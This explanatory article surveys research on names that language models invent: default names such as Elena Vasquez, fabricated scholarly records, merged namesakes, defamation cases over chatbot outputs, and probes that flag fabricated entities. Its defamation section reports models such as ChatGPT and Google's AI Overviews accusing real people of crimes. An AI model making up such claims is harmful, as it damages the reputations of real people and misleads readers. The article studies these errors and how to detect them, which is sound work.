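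Zhong and colleagues next used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the association between citations and error passes through this internal signal. The method separates the part of an association that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. The predicted citation score accounted for 67.3% of the association in Qwen (95% confidence interval 57.3–76.7%) and 51.9% in Mistral (43.3–61.0%).

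These percentages don't show that the signal causes the errors. A paper's actual citation count is an imperfect measure of how often it appeared in training, and the score from the activations may be a better one. If so, that would explain much of the association between the score and the errors, even if the model never used the signal when writing names.

To test for a causal effect, they steered each model on 50 papers that it normally attributed correctly. They computed the difference between the average activations for correctly and incorrectly attributed papers, then pushed the activations towards the incorrect side. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Random pushes of the same size also raised the error rate, to 30–48% in Qwen and 48–52% in Mistral. A push along the direction that predicts citation count raised it to 58% in Qwen and 64% in Mistral,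 a smaller margin over the random pushes.

Pushing the signal in the opposite direction did not make the models name the right authors for papers they had got wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore do not claim that the signal is the mechanism behind the errors, or that adjusting it could fix them.

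## Names that models invent by default, and where they come from

When Zhong and colleagues asked models to say who wrote obscure papers, the wrong answers covered a realistic mix of names. Answers become far more repetitive when someone asks a model to invent a person. Voss reports in *AI Names* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked 100 times to name a software developer in a novel, answered "Marcus Chen" every time. The same model named a woman from York "Eleanor Hartley" in 50 of 100 answers, a spaceship pilot "Kira Voss" in 31, and a plumber "Mario Castellano" in 17.

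These default names have since spread from chatbots to websites and scholarly databases, where they look like the names of real people.

### Favourite names and favourite pairs

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) looked for default names in nine Claude models, ten versions of GPT and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used sets of 30 prompts. In one set, they asked for a single fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of an imaginary paper. In another, they asked for two fictional scientists who work together, and in a third, which they gave only to Claude and Gemini, they asked for three.

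The most common names differed by model family. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, used Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers to the single-expert prompts, and 23% of its answers to the pair prompts included both her and Marcus Chen. Gemini used Aris Thorne in 93% of its single-expert answers and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of its pair answers. GPT's most common name was Elara Voss, at 23%, and it didn't regularly pair her with another character.

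Each of these rates is based on only 30 answers. Claude gave its pair in seven answers (23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 41%), and Gemini gave its pair in 11 (37%, with an interval of about 22% to 54%), so these figures don't show that Gemini repeats its pair more often than Claude repeats its own.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the names in a pair appear together far more often than chance would predict, but this isn't clear for Sonnet 4. Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of its pair answers and Marcus Chen in 30%. If the model had picked the names independently, both would have appeared in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of answers, not far below the observed 23%. The results for the three models below it in the table are better evidence of a real pairing, although the numbers of answers are small.

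| Model | Elena Vasquez | Marcus Chen | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 30% | 23% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. Sonnet 4's rate for Elena Vasquez on single-expert prompts is 66% in one table, 67% in another and 73% in the text. The first two are probably both 20 out of 30, but 73% would be 22 out of 30. The text describes a steady decline to 7% in Sonnet 4.6, but the table shows a fall to 6% in Sonnet 4.5, a rise to 30% in Opus 4.5 and then another fall.

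Brzozowski and Chung infer from the overall decline that Anthropic actively suppressed the names. It may have, but new training data or a change in training method could also have replaced them without anyone intending it. Brzozowski and Chung also call the pair "fully extinct" in Sonnet 4.6, where it appeared in none of the 30 answers, but the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. Sonnet 4.5 gave the name Marcus Chen every time Voss asked for a software developer, but in only 10% of its answers to the pair prompts. Since both tests asked for fictional people, neither measures how often a model would credit a real paper to Elena Vasquez.

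### Why the choice is so narrow

Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a model's answers to a repeated open request cluster on a few options, such as a handful of names when the model has learned thousands.

Models have usually learned plenty of alternatives to their default names. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write more than 1.1 million poems. Every model used at least 3,794 different words in rhymes, yet every one put "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other favourite words were specific to one model family, as the name Elena Vasquez is to Claude. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on the model, while no model from another family used it in more than 2%.

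Preference training, the part of post-training that uses people's choices between answers, is a likely cause of these default names. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer answers that a model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Rewarding those choices makes such answers even more likely. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives one name a probability of 4% and another 2%, and training in effect squares all the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first name goes from being twice as likely as the second to four times as likely, and repeating the process makes it 16 times as likely. Fine-tuning on example answers does not inherently favor likely answers in this way, and the same paper found that it can leave a model's output either less or more varied than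 the examples.

This explains why a model repeats certain names, but not why it repeats these particular ones. Their popularity among parents is not the reason. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compares the five most common names in machine-written stories with the top five in official name registers, for four languages. The French lists were the only pair to share a name, Leo, which belonged to 16.6% of the generated characters and 0.7% of the babies.

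### Searching the training data for Elias and Elara

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, searched training data for the source of some default names. They gave four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five versions of the request "write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Three were names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven were occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and the last was "lighthouse", which appeared in half of all the stories.

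"Elias" appeared on average 2,428 times per million words across the models, compared with 2.7 times in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The rate differed greatly between models. It was 10,752 per million words for Google's Gemini and nine for Claude. GPT used "Mara" more often than "Elias", and the Allen Institute's OLMo used "Elara" more often.

The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the 11 words. They used a classifier to pick out fiction, but in a test, about a quarter of the passages it selected were not fiction. Since they searched only OLMo's data, the fairest comparison is with OLMo's own stories. The table gives uses per million words.

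| Name | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining | Fiction in post-training | OLMo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |

All three names were more common in the post-training stories than in the novels or the pretraining fiction, but OLMo used Elara about 60 times more often than the post-training stories did. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. (The paper's breakdown by training stage adds up to 3,010.) The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Since the 11 words include "baker" and "mayor", many of these stories may contain none of the three names.

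Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this result as "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno claim less. They say the prevalence of these words in the training data can't explain how often models use them. As a hypothesis for others to test, they suggest that post-training may have steered models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and towards harmless tales about lighthouses.

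The evidence is a comparison of name frequencies. It shows where the names were relatively common, but not what OLMo would have written without the 3,053 stories. One could test that by repeating the post-training without them and counting the names again.

Models might still use the name Elara if the post-training stories were removed, for two reasons. First, a name with a low rate in pretraining data can still appear there many times. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elara" 0.7 times per million words across about 3.9 billion pretraining documents. If the average document had 500 words, that would be more than a million uses, some of them presumably about the moon of Jupiter. Preference training could have amplified an association that was already there. Second, most of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so another language model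 may have written some of them. In that case, the names were already that model's defaults and came from an earlier source.

An experiment with a different invented person comes closer to a causal test. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents written by Claude Sonnet. The documents contained false facts about five unrelated subjects, including cake baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. In them, Claude had also presented a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" as an expert on all five subjects.

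To see what the fine-tuning had added, Brzozowski and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its original version. For each possible next token they computed

score = 2 log *P*(fine-tuned) − log *P*(original),

which favours tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "Elena" and "Maria" a probability of 10% each, while the original gave "Elena" 1% and "Maria" 10%. The method then makes "Elena" ten times as likely as "Maria". Starting from nothing or from a single word such as "The", the models wrote about Dr Rodriguez in between 3 and 40 of 50 texts, depending on the model and subject. For four of the subjects, she was in 25% to 56% of the training documents, and the method recovered her at between 0.3 and 1.0 times that rate.

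The name Dr Rodriguez is hard to explain without the fine-tuning documents, because the models being compared differ only in that training. But the comparison removes all the documents on a subject, including those that don't mention her. In the cake-baking results, she was in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the output, so how often a name appears in the training text does not by itself determine how often the model produces it.

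### Banning the favourites

Telling a model not to use its favourite names can lead it to adopt new ones. To measure this, Mozo Quesada and colleagues calculate the probability that two characters picked at random from a set of stories share a name. If there are *N* characters and name *i* belongs to *c*ᵢ of them,

collision probability = Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

Suppose a model writes stories with ten characters. Four are called Elara, three are called Elias, and the other three have unique names. The collision probability, which is the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name, is (4 × 3 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 20%. If someone bans Elara and Elias, and the model then calls four characters Hemlock and gives the other six unique names, the probability falls to 12/90, or 13%, all of it due to the new favourite.

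Much the same happened in their experiment, which covered 20 models and 44,782 stories. When they banned each model's 20 most common names, the part of the collision probability that came from known favourites fell from 7.0% to 0.2% on average, but new favourites contributed 1.4%. Hemlock appeared 44 times in the stories of one Gemma model, and Fitzwilliam became the top name for another. The averages contradict the paper's claim that the new names concentrate "just as heavily" as the old ones, since the ban removed most of the repetition.

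The averages leave out Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names. It then used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times, and its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. In English stories, the ban also reduced the share of characters whose first names appear in an official register from 52% to 20%.

Another approach worked much better. The model wrote the story with placeholders and then proposed five sets of names, each with a stated probability, and the program drew one set. This reduced collisions by 89%, and rejecting names that had already appeared too often brought the reduction to 95%. So these models, like the ones that wrote the poems, could produce other names but seldom did so by default.

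A list of known default names is a poor test of whether a name is real, because a newer model, or one with different instructions, may default to names that are not on the list.

### From chatbots to scholarly records

People were inventing researchers before chatbots existed. Retraction Watch's *What's in a name?* (2023) described apparently fake co-authors whose supposed universities did not list them on their websites. Language models make it much easier to invent such people, though some can be found more easily because they have the models' default names.

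Brzozowski and Chung found many fabricated records on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can upload a document there and get a *DOI*, a permanent identifier that links to the document's record. Brzozowski and Chung searched for two journal titles that they had seen alongside default names, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, lists neither exact title. The search returned 1,661 records, of which they classify 1,655 as fabricated. The other six were legitimate papers from a real journal with a similar name.

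The fabricated records have publication dates from 2020 to 2023, which the uploader chose. DataCite, the organisation that registers Zenodo's DOIs, adds its own timestamp, which the uploader can't change. For 99% of the records, that timestamp is from March or April 2026. The paper lists 991 uploads for March and 666 for April, two more than the total of 1,655, but this error doesn't affect the evidence of backdating.

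Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the search had not used her name. Liam Chen came second with 74, but he was not a default in any of the models that Brzozowski and Chung tested. Whoever produced the records must have had other sources of names, so finding Elena Vasquez among the authors doesn't show that Claude wrote all the papers.

Brzozowski and Chung found 436 publication records with default names on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. One profile lists 35 uncited papers on subjects from oil refineries to agricultural extension. One of these papers names both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as authors, which suggests that its author list combines default names from two model families. The number of pages combining two default surnames rose to a peak of 62 a month in April 2026, while the number with similar combinations of ordinary surnames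 stayed between 2 and 11 a month. Brzozowski and Chung propose using the dates of such papers to tell when particular models were in use. But the dates can't show this very precisely, because all six default surnames became more common in December 2025, whichever model they came from.

The names also appear outside academic publishing. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that a company selling supposedly human medical research listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder, and removed her after the outlet exposed it. A false rumour on Facebook about a man killed by US Border Patrol agents quoted a nonexistent "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez". People can also spread the names without using a language model. Brzozowski and Chung found a website template with a placeholder testimonial from Elena Vasquez, which appears on any site whose owner does not replace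 it.

Records like those on Zenodo make a fabricated name appear to have a source. Suppose a chatbot cites "Vasquez (2021)" on a new material and a careful reader looks it up. The reader may find a record with the right name and year, a plausible title, a journal and a working DOI. The date seems to rule out a chatbot as the author, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021. A chatbot that searches the web could also mistake the record for a real source. Checking the DataCite timestamp and looking for the journal in Crossref would expose the problem, but few readers know to do either.

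This has not yet spread very far. In May 2026 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar contained none of the 1,655 records, but it did have two papers by Elara Voss.

Later models may also learn from these pages. One model might produce "Elena Vasquez" as a likely-sounding name, and its successor's training data could then include 77 papers under that name. The successor might treat her as a known author, and anyone who searched its training data would find documents that seem to confirm she exists. Brzozowski told 404 Media that this feedback may soon make it harder to tell from a name which model wrote a text. The effect on models is still a prediction, because nearly all the Zenodo records are too recent to have influenced the models he and Chung tested.

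### Where the history of an invented name ends

A default name can have a long history without referring to anyone. If a chatbot summarises one of the Zenodo papers and credits it to Elena Vasquez, the name comes from the record, where a person or program entered it in the list of authors. If the name was invented, the chain ends there in what Donnellan calls a block. The reader can still establish the word link by finding the record, but the name has no bearer.

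The wording may go back further, to training documents about real people called Elena Vasquez. Brzozowski and Chung note that such people certainly exist. But they are in the same position as the teacher's neighbour George Smith, so the records are not about them. Evans's theory gives the same result. The information about the author in the Zenodo records doesn't come from the life of any real Elena Vasquez, so no real Elena Vasquez is its dominant source.

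Brzozowski and Chung found an imaginary Dr Vasquez who was a volcanologist on one website and a therapist on another. If separate requests to a model produced these two, they are separate inventions. The name wasn't copied from one page to the other, and the history of each name ends in its own block. Proof that the volcanologist is invented therefore doesn't settle whether a therapist with the same name is. By contrast, everything people say about Jacob Horn goes back to the same forged papers.

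A fabricated name can also accompany a claim that has a real source. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a preprint that seemed to be a reworded version of a paper by the data scientist Elle O'Brien and two colleagues. The preprint's six listed authors did not exist, and the aim was apparently to increase citations to someone else's work. Any finding that survived the rewording still has a claim link to O'Brien's paper.

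An invented name may later come to refer to a real person. Suppose a scholarly database mistakenly adds the 77 Zenodo papers to the profile of a real materials scientist called Elena Vasquez. People who read the profile would then use the name to refer to her and credit her with work that no one did. The name "Madagascar" came to refer to the island through a similar mistake.

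## Namesakes and false statements about real people

Many of the false statements models write are about real people. Sometimes a model combines facts about several *namesakes*, different people who share one name, into a description that fits none of them. In other cases it identifies the right person but makes up what that person did.

### How two people become one

Documents seldom identify which Elena Vasquez they are about, except through details such as her job or city. Pretraining doesn't require a model to represent each woman with that name separately.

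A model could mix up two people with the same name because a person's attributes build up at the name's last token, and both names have the same tokens. A description before the name, as in "the cellist Elena Vasquez", can help the model separate them at that token. In "Elena Vasquez, the cellist", the description comes too late for that, though it can still affect what the model writes next. With no description, the model may start with facts about one Elena Vasquez and continue with facts about another. A system that searches the web can make the same mistake if the search returns pages about both women.

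Suppose that one Elena Vasquez is a sleep researcher and another is a cellist, and that a model writes a biography with five statements.

| Statement | True of the researcher? | True of the cellist? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Valencia in 1968. | Yes | No |
| She studied psychology in Madrid. | Yes | No |
| She joined a Seattle orchestra in 1994. | No | Yes |
| She has published 40 papers on sleep. | Yes | No |
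| She teaches at a summer school in Oregon. | No | Yes |

A fact checker who takes the five statements one at a time will find support for each, because each is true of some person named Elena Vasquez. The biography is still false, because no one Elena Vasquez fits all five statements.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows a flaw in a standard way of scoring long answers. Min and colleagues' FActScore splits a text into short claims called *atomic facts*, checks each one and reports the percentage that a reference source supports. This assumes that a combination of true claims is itself true. To study cases where the assumption fails, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to more than one entity in Wikipedia.

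Their alternative, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups. For each group *g*, it looks for the entity *e*(*g*) that best matches the facts in the group, and then checks all of them against that entity:

score = Σ (facts in *g* that are true of *e*(*g*)) / (all facts in the text),

where the sum runs over the groups. If the five statements about Elena Vasquez form one group, the best match is the researcher, and the score falls from 100% to 60%. If the model had written about "another Elena Vasquez, a cellist", the statements could form two groups, and the score would go back to 100%.

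A score of 60% doesn't show whether the two failed statements about the researcher were invented or are true of someone else with the same name. To find out, one has to check them against other people with that name. The method also depends on its reference source. If the cellist has no Wikipedia article, her two facts will look like inventions.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests the related problem of whether models recognize that a name belongs to a person. It puts roughly 12,000 names, including surnames such as Adomite (which sounds like a mineral), in sentences that would make sense whether or not the name was a person's. It excludes names that also belong to something else, so it doesn't measure how often models merge namesakes.

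### Whom a merged portrait is about

A biography that merges two namesakes can be about one of them by Kripke's chain and the other by Evans's dominant source of information. Suppose a user pastes in a concert programme that lists the cellist and asks for her biography. The model copies the name from the programme but takes nearly everything else from what it learned about the researcher. Kripke's chain runs from the name through the programme to the cellist, so the biography is about the cellist and is mostly false. On Evans's account, the biography is about the researcher, because she is the source of most of the information, and it is mostly true.

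D-FActScore would also assign the statements to the researcher, but only because they fit her best. If the model garbled her details so badly that they happened to fit a third Elena Vasquez better, D-FActScore would assign them to that woman instead, as the description theory would and Evans's theory would not.

The chain of reference for a name in a closed-book answer often runs through the user's question. Someone who hears a cellist named Elena Vasquez play and then asks "Who is Elena Vasquez?" is asking about the cellist, and on Kripke's picture the name in the answer plausibly takes its reference from the question. If so, any statements in the answer about Vasquez's sleep research are false statements about the cellist.

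It is harder to say whom the text is about when the model introduces the name itself and documents about both women contributed to it. One could hold that each use of the name refers to the woman in the documents that use came from. Every sentence might then be true, and the text would mislead only by suggesting that they are all about the same woman. But this view is hard to maintain for a biography that uses the name once and then "she", since the pronoun should refer to whoever the name referred to. Evans's theory doesn't settle the case either if the information comes from the two women about equally, because neither is then the dominant source.

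Kripke's verdict is usually more useful for checking facts, because the user wants to know about a particular person, and a statement that is true only of her namesake is a wrong answer.

### Invented accusations

When a false statement is about the right person, the bearer link holds but the claim link is missing. Some of the best-documented examples come from defamation lawsuits, in which people seek damages for false statements that harm their reputation. Much of the evidence is one party's account, and most of the cases have not reached a final judgment.

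In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes two conversations. In the first, Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In the second, he gave only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access, but it later produced a summary in which the defendant was the radio host Mark Walters, accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

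Walters is a real person and a spokesman for the foundation, but the lawsuit did not accuse him of anything. The model apparently filled a role in its answer with someone associated with the group. OpenAI treats the answer as a false summary of the real lawsuit. In his brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), Walters instead says the answer described a lawsuit against him by Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder. On that reading, the model invented the lawsuit too.

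Walters lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) explains that the Georgia court gave several independent reasons: a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance for other cases.

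Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT who he was. It wrote that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. In its *Complaint* (2025) to Norway's data protection authority, the campaign group noyb points out that the story was false but some details were right. Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between the sons in the story was close to the real one.

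Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that Noyb searched newspaper archives and found no real case behind the story. According to The Decoder, it is unclear where ChatGPT got the correct details. They may have come from training data about Holmen or been lucky guesses. The name sounds Norwegian, and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Many people also ask chatbots about themselves, and those whose answers happen to include correct details are more likely to be alarmed and complain. Three matching details make a coincidence less likely but don't rule it out.

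OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). Newer versions can search the web and no longer repeat the story. Ireland's data protection authority has since taken over as the lead regulator, and noyb still listed the case as pending about ten months after filing it in March 2025.

### Real scandals attached to the wrong name

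The solar installer Wolf River Electric is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the full complaint, quotes an Overview stating that the company was facing a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general for deceptive sales practices. The Overview cited four sources. The company alleges that none supports the claim and that two never mention it.

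The two sources that don't mention Wolf River are about a real lawsuit, which the attorney general brought in 2022 against other solar companies and lenders. A second Overview listed Wolf River among the companies he had sued that year. A third listed it among the "solar lending companies" he had sued, although Wolf River does not offer loans. The first Overview came from a search for "wolf river electric lawsuit", which could easily have brought up pages about lawsuits against the company's competitors. The model then seems to have linked one of those lawsuits to the company in the query.

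Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* also reports that the state never sued Wolf River and that customers cancelled contracts after reading Google's results. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the statements were defamatory.

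A court in Munich found a similar mix-up in Google's Overviews, which had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the court concluded that the system had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious, and that none of the linked pages made the connection. The court issued a temporary injunction, which Google disputes (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

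These mistakes resemble merged namesakes, but the two people don't need to share a name. Appearing in the same documents may be enough. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a long-serving court reporter whom ChatGPT described as the criminal in cases he had covered. His name was in the articles because he wrote them. If the reference source covered the reporter, D-FActScore would catch such an error, and so would ordinary FActScore, since the claim isn't true of anyone else with his name.

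The case of the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac may also belong here, but its cause is less clear. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports his allegation that an AI Overview listed him as convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online, and as being on the national sex offender registry. He learned of it in December 2025, when one of his concerts was cancelled by the Sipekne'katik First Nation, which later apologised publicly. A Google spokesperson said at the time that Overviews sometimes misinterpret web content. That would be consistent with confusing him with another man, but the article identifies neither a namesake nor a web page behind the claim. MacIsaac sued for at least 1.5 million Canadian dollars in February 2026 but filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation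 lawsuit*), so no court ruled on his allegations.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his lawsuit over claims by Google's AI that he had a criminal record and had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Part of his evidence is an output from the AI stating that it had shown false claims about him to 2,843,917 users. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains, Google objected that Starbuck could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on this figure. The judge had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour at that stage, so her decision is not evidence that the figure is correct.

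### Whom readers take the text to be about

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that in a Georgia defamation case, the question is whether people could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about the person who sues. Because this depends on readers, a defamation court does not need to know where a name came from. Kripke's and Evans's accounts, by contrast, depend on the history of the name or the information.

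The answers can therefore differ. Suppose a model invents a Dr Elena Vasquez who faked her data on sleep, and a real sleep researcher has the same name. The name in the text refers to no one on either philosophical account, but the researcher's colleagues may reasonably think the text is about her. If a portrait merges the cellist and the researcher, the cellist's friends and the researcher's colleagues could each recognise the woman they know, and both women could have grounds to complain.

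Readers must also take the statement seriously, and courts disagree about how much warnings matter. The Georgia court gave weight to ChatGPT's disclaimers and to Riehl's earlier experience with made-up answers. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the linked pages, but the court held that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally remove liability for it.

noyb's complaint relies on a rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that personal data must be accurate, whoever reads them. The complaint therefore doesn't depend on whether readers believed the story about Holmen, who knew it was false and so would be a poor witness under the Georgia test. noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. This may be difficult. According to heise online, when noyb complained in 2024 about a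 wrong date of birth, OpenAI responded that it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data.

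## Detecting fabricated names from internal activations

Few readers will look up every name in a long answer. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, could help by flagging doubtful names while the model is still writing. The recognition features in Gemma respond to whether a name in a question is familiar. Detecting fabricated names is harder because a probe must also classify names that the model introduces, including real names used in the wrong place.

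### Building a probe

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built such probes in four steps:

1. They gave a model thousands of requests for long answers about specialised topics, notable people and American court cases. Each request asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, and some also asked for references.
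2. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picked out the *entities* in each answer, such as people, organisations, dates and citations. It labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".
3. They matched each entity to the exact tokens in the answer and discarded any that they could not find there, since Claude occasionally labelled text that the answer did not contain.
4. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from the activations at those tokens. Both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" counted as fabricated.

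They labelled entities instead of whole claims because a name occupies a definite run of tokens, while a claim may be spread across a sentence. But Claude's instructions also required each entity to be correct in its context, so if an answer credits a real sleep researcher with a study she never ran, her name should count as fabricated. A real researcher's name may also count as fabricated if she is too obscure for Claude to find.

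The simplest classifier is a *linear probe*. For token *i* it computes

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*),

where **h**ᵢ is the activation vector at that token, **w** is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so that 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Obeso and colleagues took **h** from a layer about 95% of the way through the network. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. If the three tokens of "Elena Vasquez" score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the name scores 0.8. Training also uses this maximum, because the mistake is often in a single token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

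A *LoRA probe* also adjusts the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two narrow matrices, **BA**, to a matrix of the model's weights, **W**. If **W** has 4,000 rows and columns and the narrow matrices are 16 wide, training sets 128,000 new numbers instead of changing 16 million. These additions can make information easier for the probe to read, but they can also change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge exam from 71% to 63%. When Obeso and colleagues penalised changes to the model's next-token probabilities, accuracy returned to 71% and the probe worked almost as well.

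### How many fabrications a probe catches

Obeso and colleagues mainly tested two of Meta's Llama models, using about 25,000 labelled answers for training. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows results for LongFact, a set of requests for factual detail, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions, which they did not use for training.

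| Method | LongFact, Llama 8B | LongFact, Llama 70B | HealthBench, Llama 8B | HealthBench, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and *semantic entropy* measures how much ten alternative continuations differ in meaning. Both measure uncertainty, which is a poor guide to fabrication in long answers, probably because there are often many true ways to continue. A model that can correctly list a researcher's co-authors may still spread its probability over several of them for the first name. A model may also give a very high probability to a default name that it has made up.

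In three other models, with less training data, the linear probes reached 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact and the LoRA probes reached 0.87 to 0.89. The probes' advantage over entropy is smaller for short answers. On trivia questions, entropy did slightly better than the linear probe in the smaller Llama model (0.94 against 0.92), though the LoRA probe beat both.

The probes still make many mistakes despite these high scores. When Obeso and colleagues set the threshold so that the LoRA probes wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the probes caught about two-thirds of the fabricated ones (68% and 72% on LongFact). Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, ten of them fabricated. The probe would flag about seven of the ten, along with nine of the 90 supported ones, so fewer than half of its 16 flags would be right. If 50 of the 100 entities were fabricated, the same probe would flag about 33 of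 them and five supported ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be right.

Obeso and colleagues also made models stop and answer "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On a set of difficult factual questions, this raised Llama 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered from 28% to 50%. But the model answered far fewer questions. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95 and right answers from 212 to 96. The researchers conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for practical use.

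A linear probe can use only one direction in the activations. In December 2025, Liang and Wang's *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* compared a linear probe with a small multilayer network, which had a higher AUC on three of four datasets. On LongFact, the multilayer probe had an AUC of 0.95 and the linear probe 0.90, but at a 10% false-positive rate they caught nearly the same share of fabrications, 70% and 69%. On HealthBench, the linear probe had the higher AUC. On another dataset, the multilayer probe caught 8% of fabricated tokens at its ordinary threshold, while the linear probe caught 58%. The accuracy column in the results also repeats the AUC in every row, apparently by mistake. These results are weak evidence that extra layers help. Liang and Wang scored tokens instead of entities, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Obeso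 and colleagues.

### Probes on other models' text

A probe usually reads the activations of the model that is writing, and outsiders can't access these for most commercial models. They can instead run the finished text through an open model and probe its activations. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested it on text from the other four. The AUC was typically within 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own text.

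Two papers from October 2026 support this approach. In one of them, *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found that a single probe on an observing model worked for text from six models. Leaving one of the six out of training lowered the AUC for its text by only about 0.02. However, their probe detects whether an answer agrees with documents supplied to the model, so the result may not carry over to names that a model produces without such documents.

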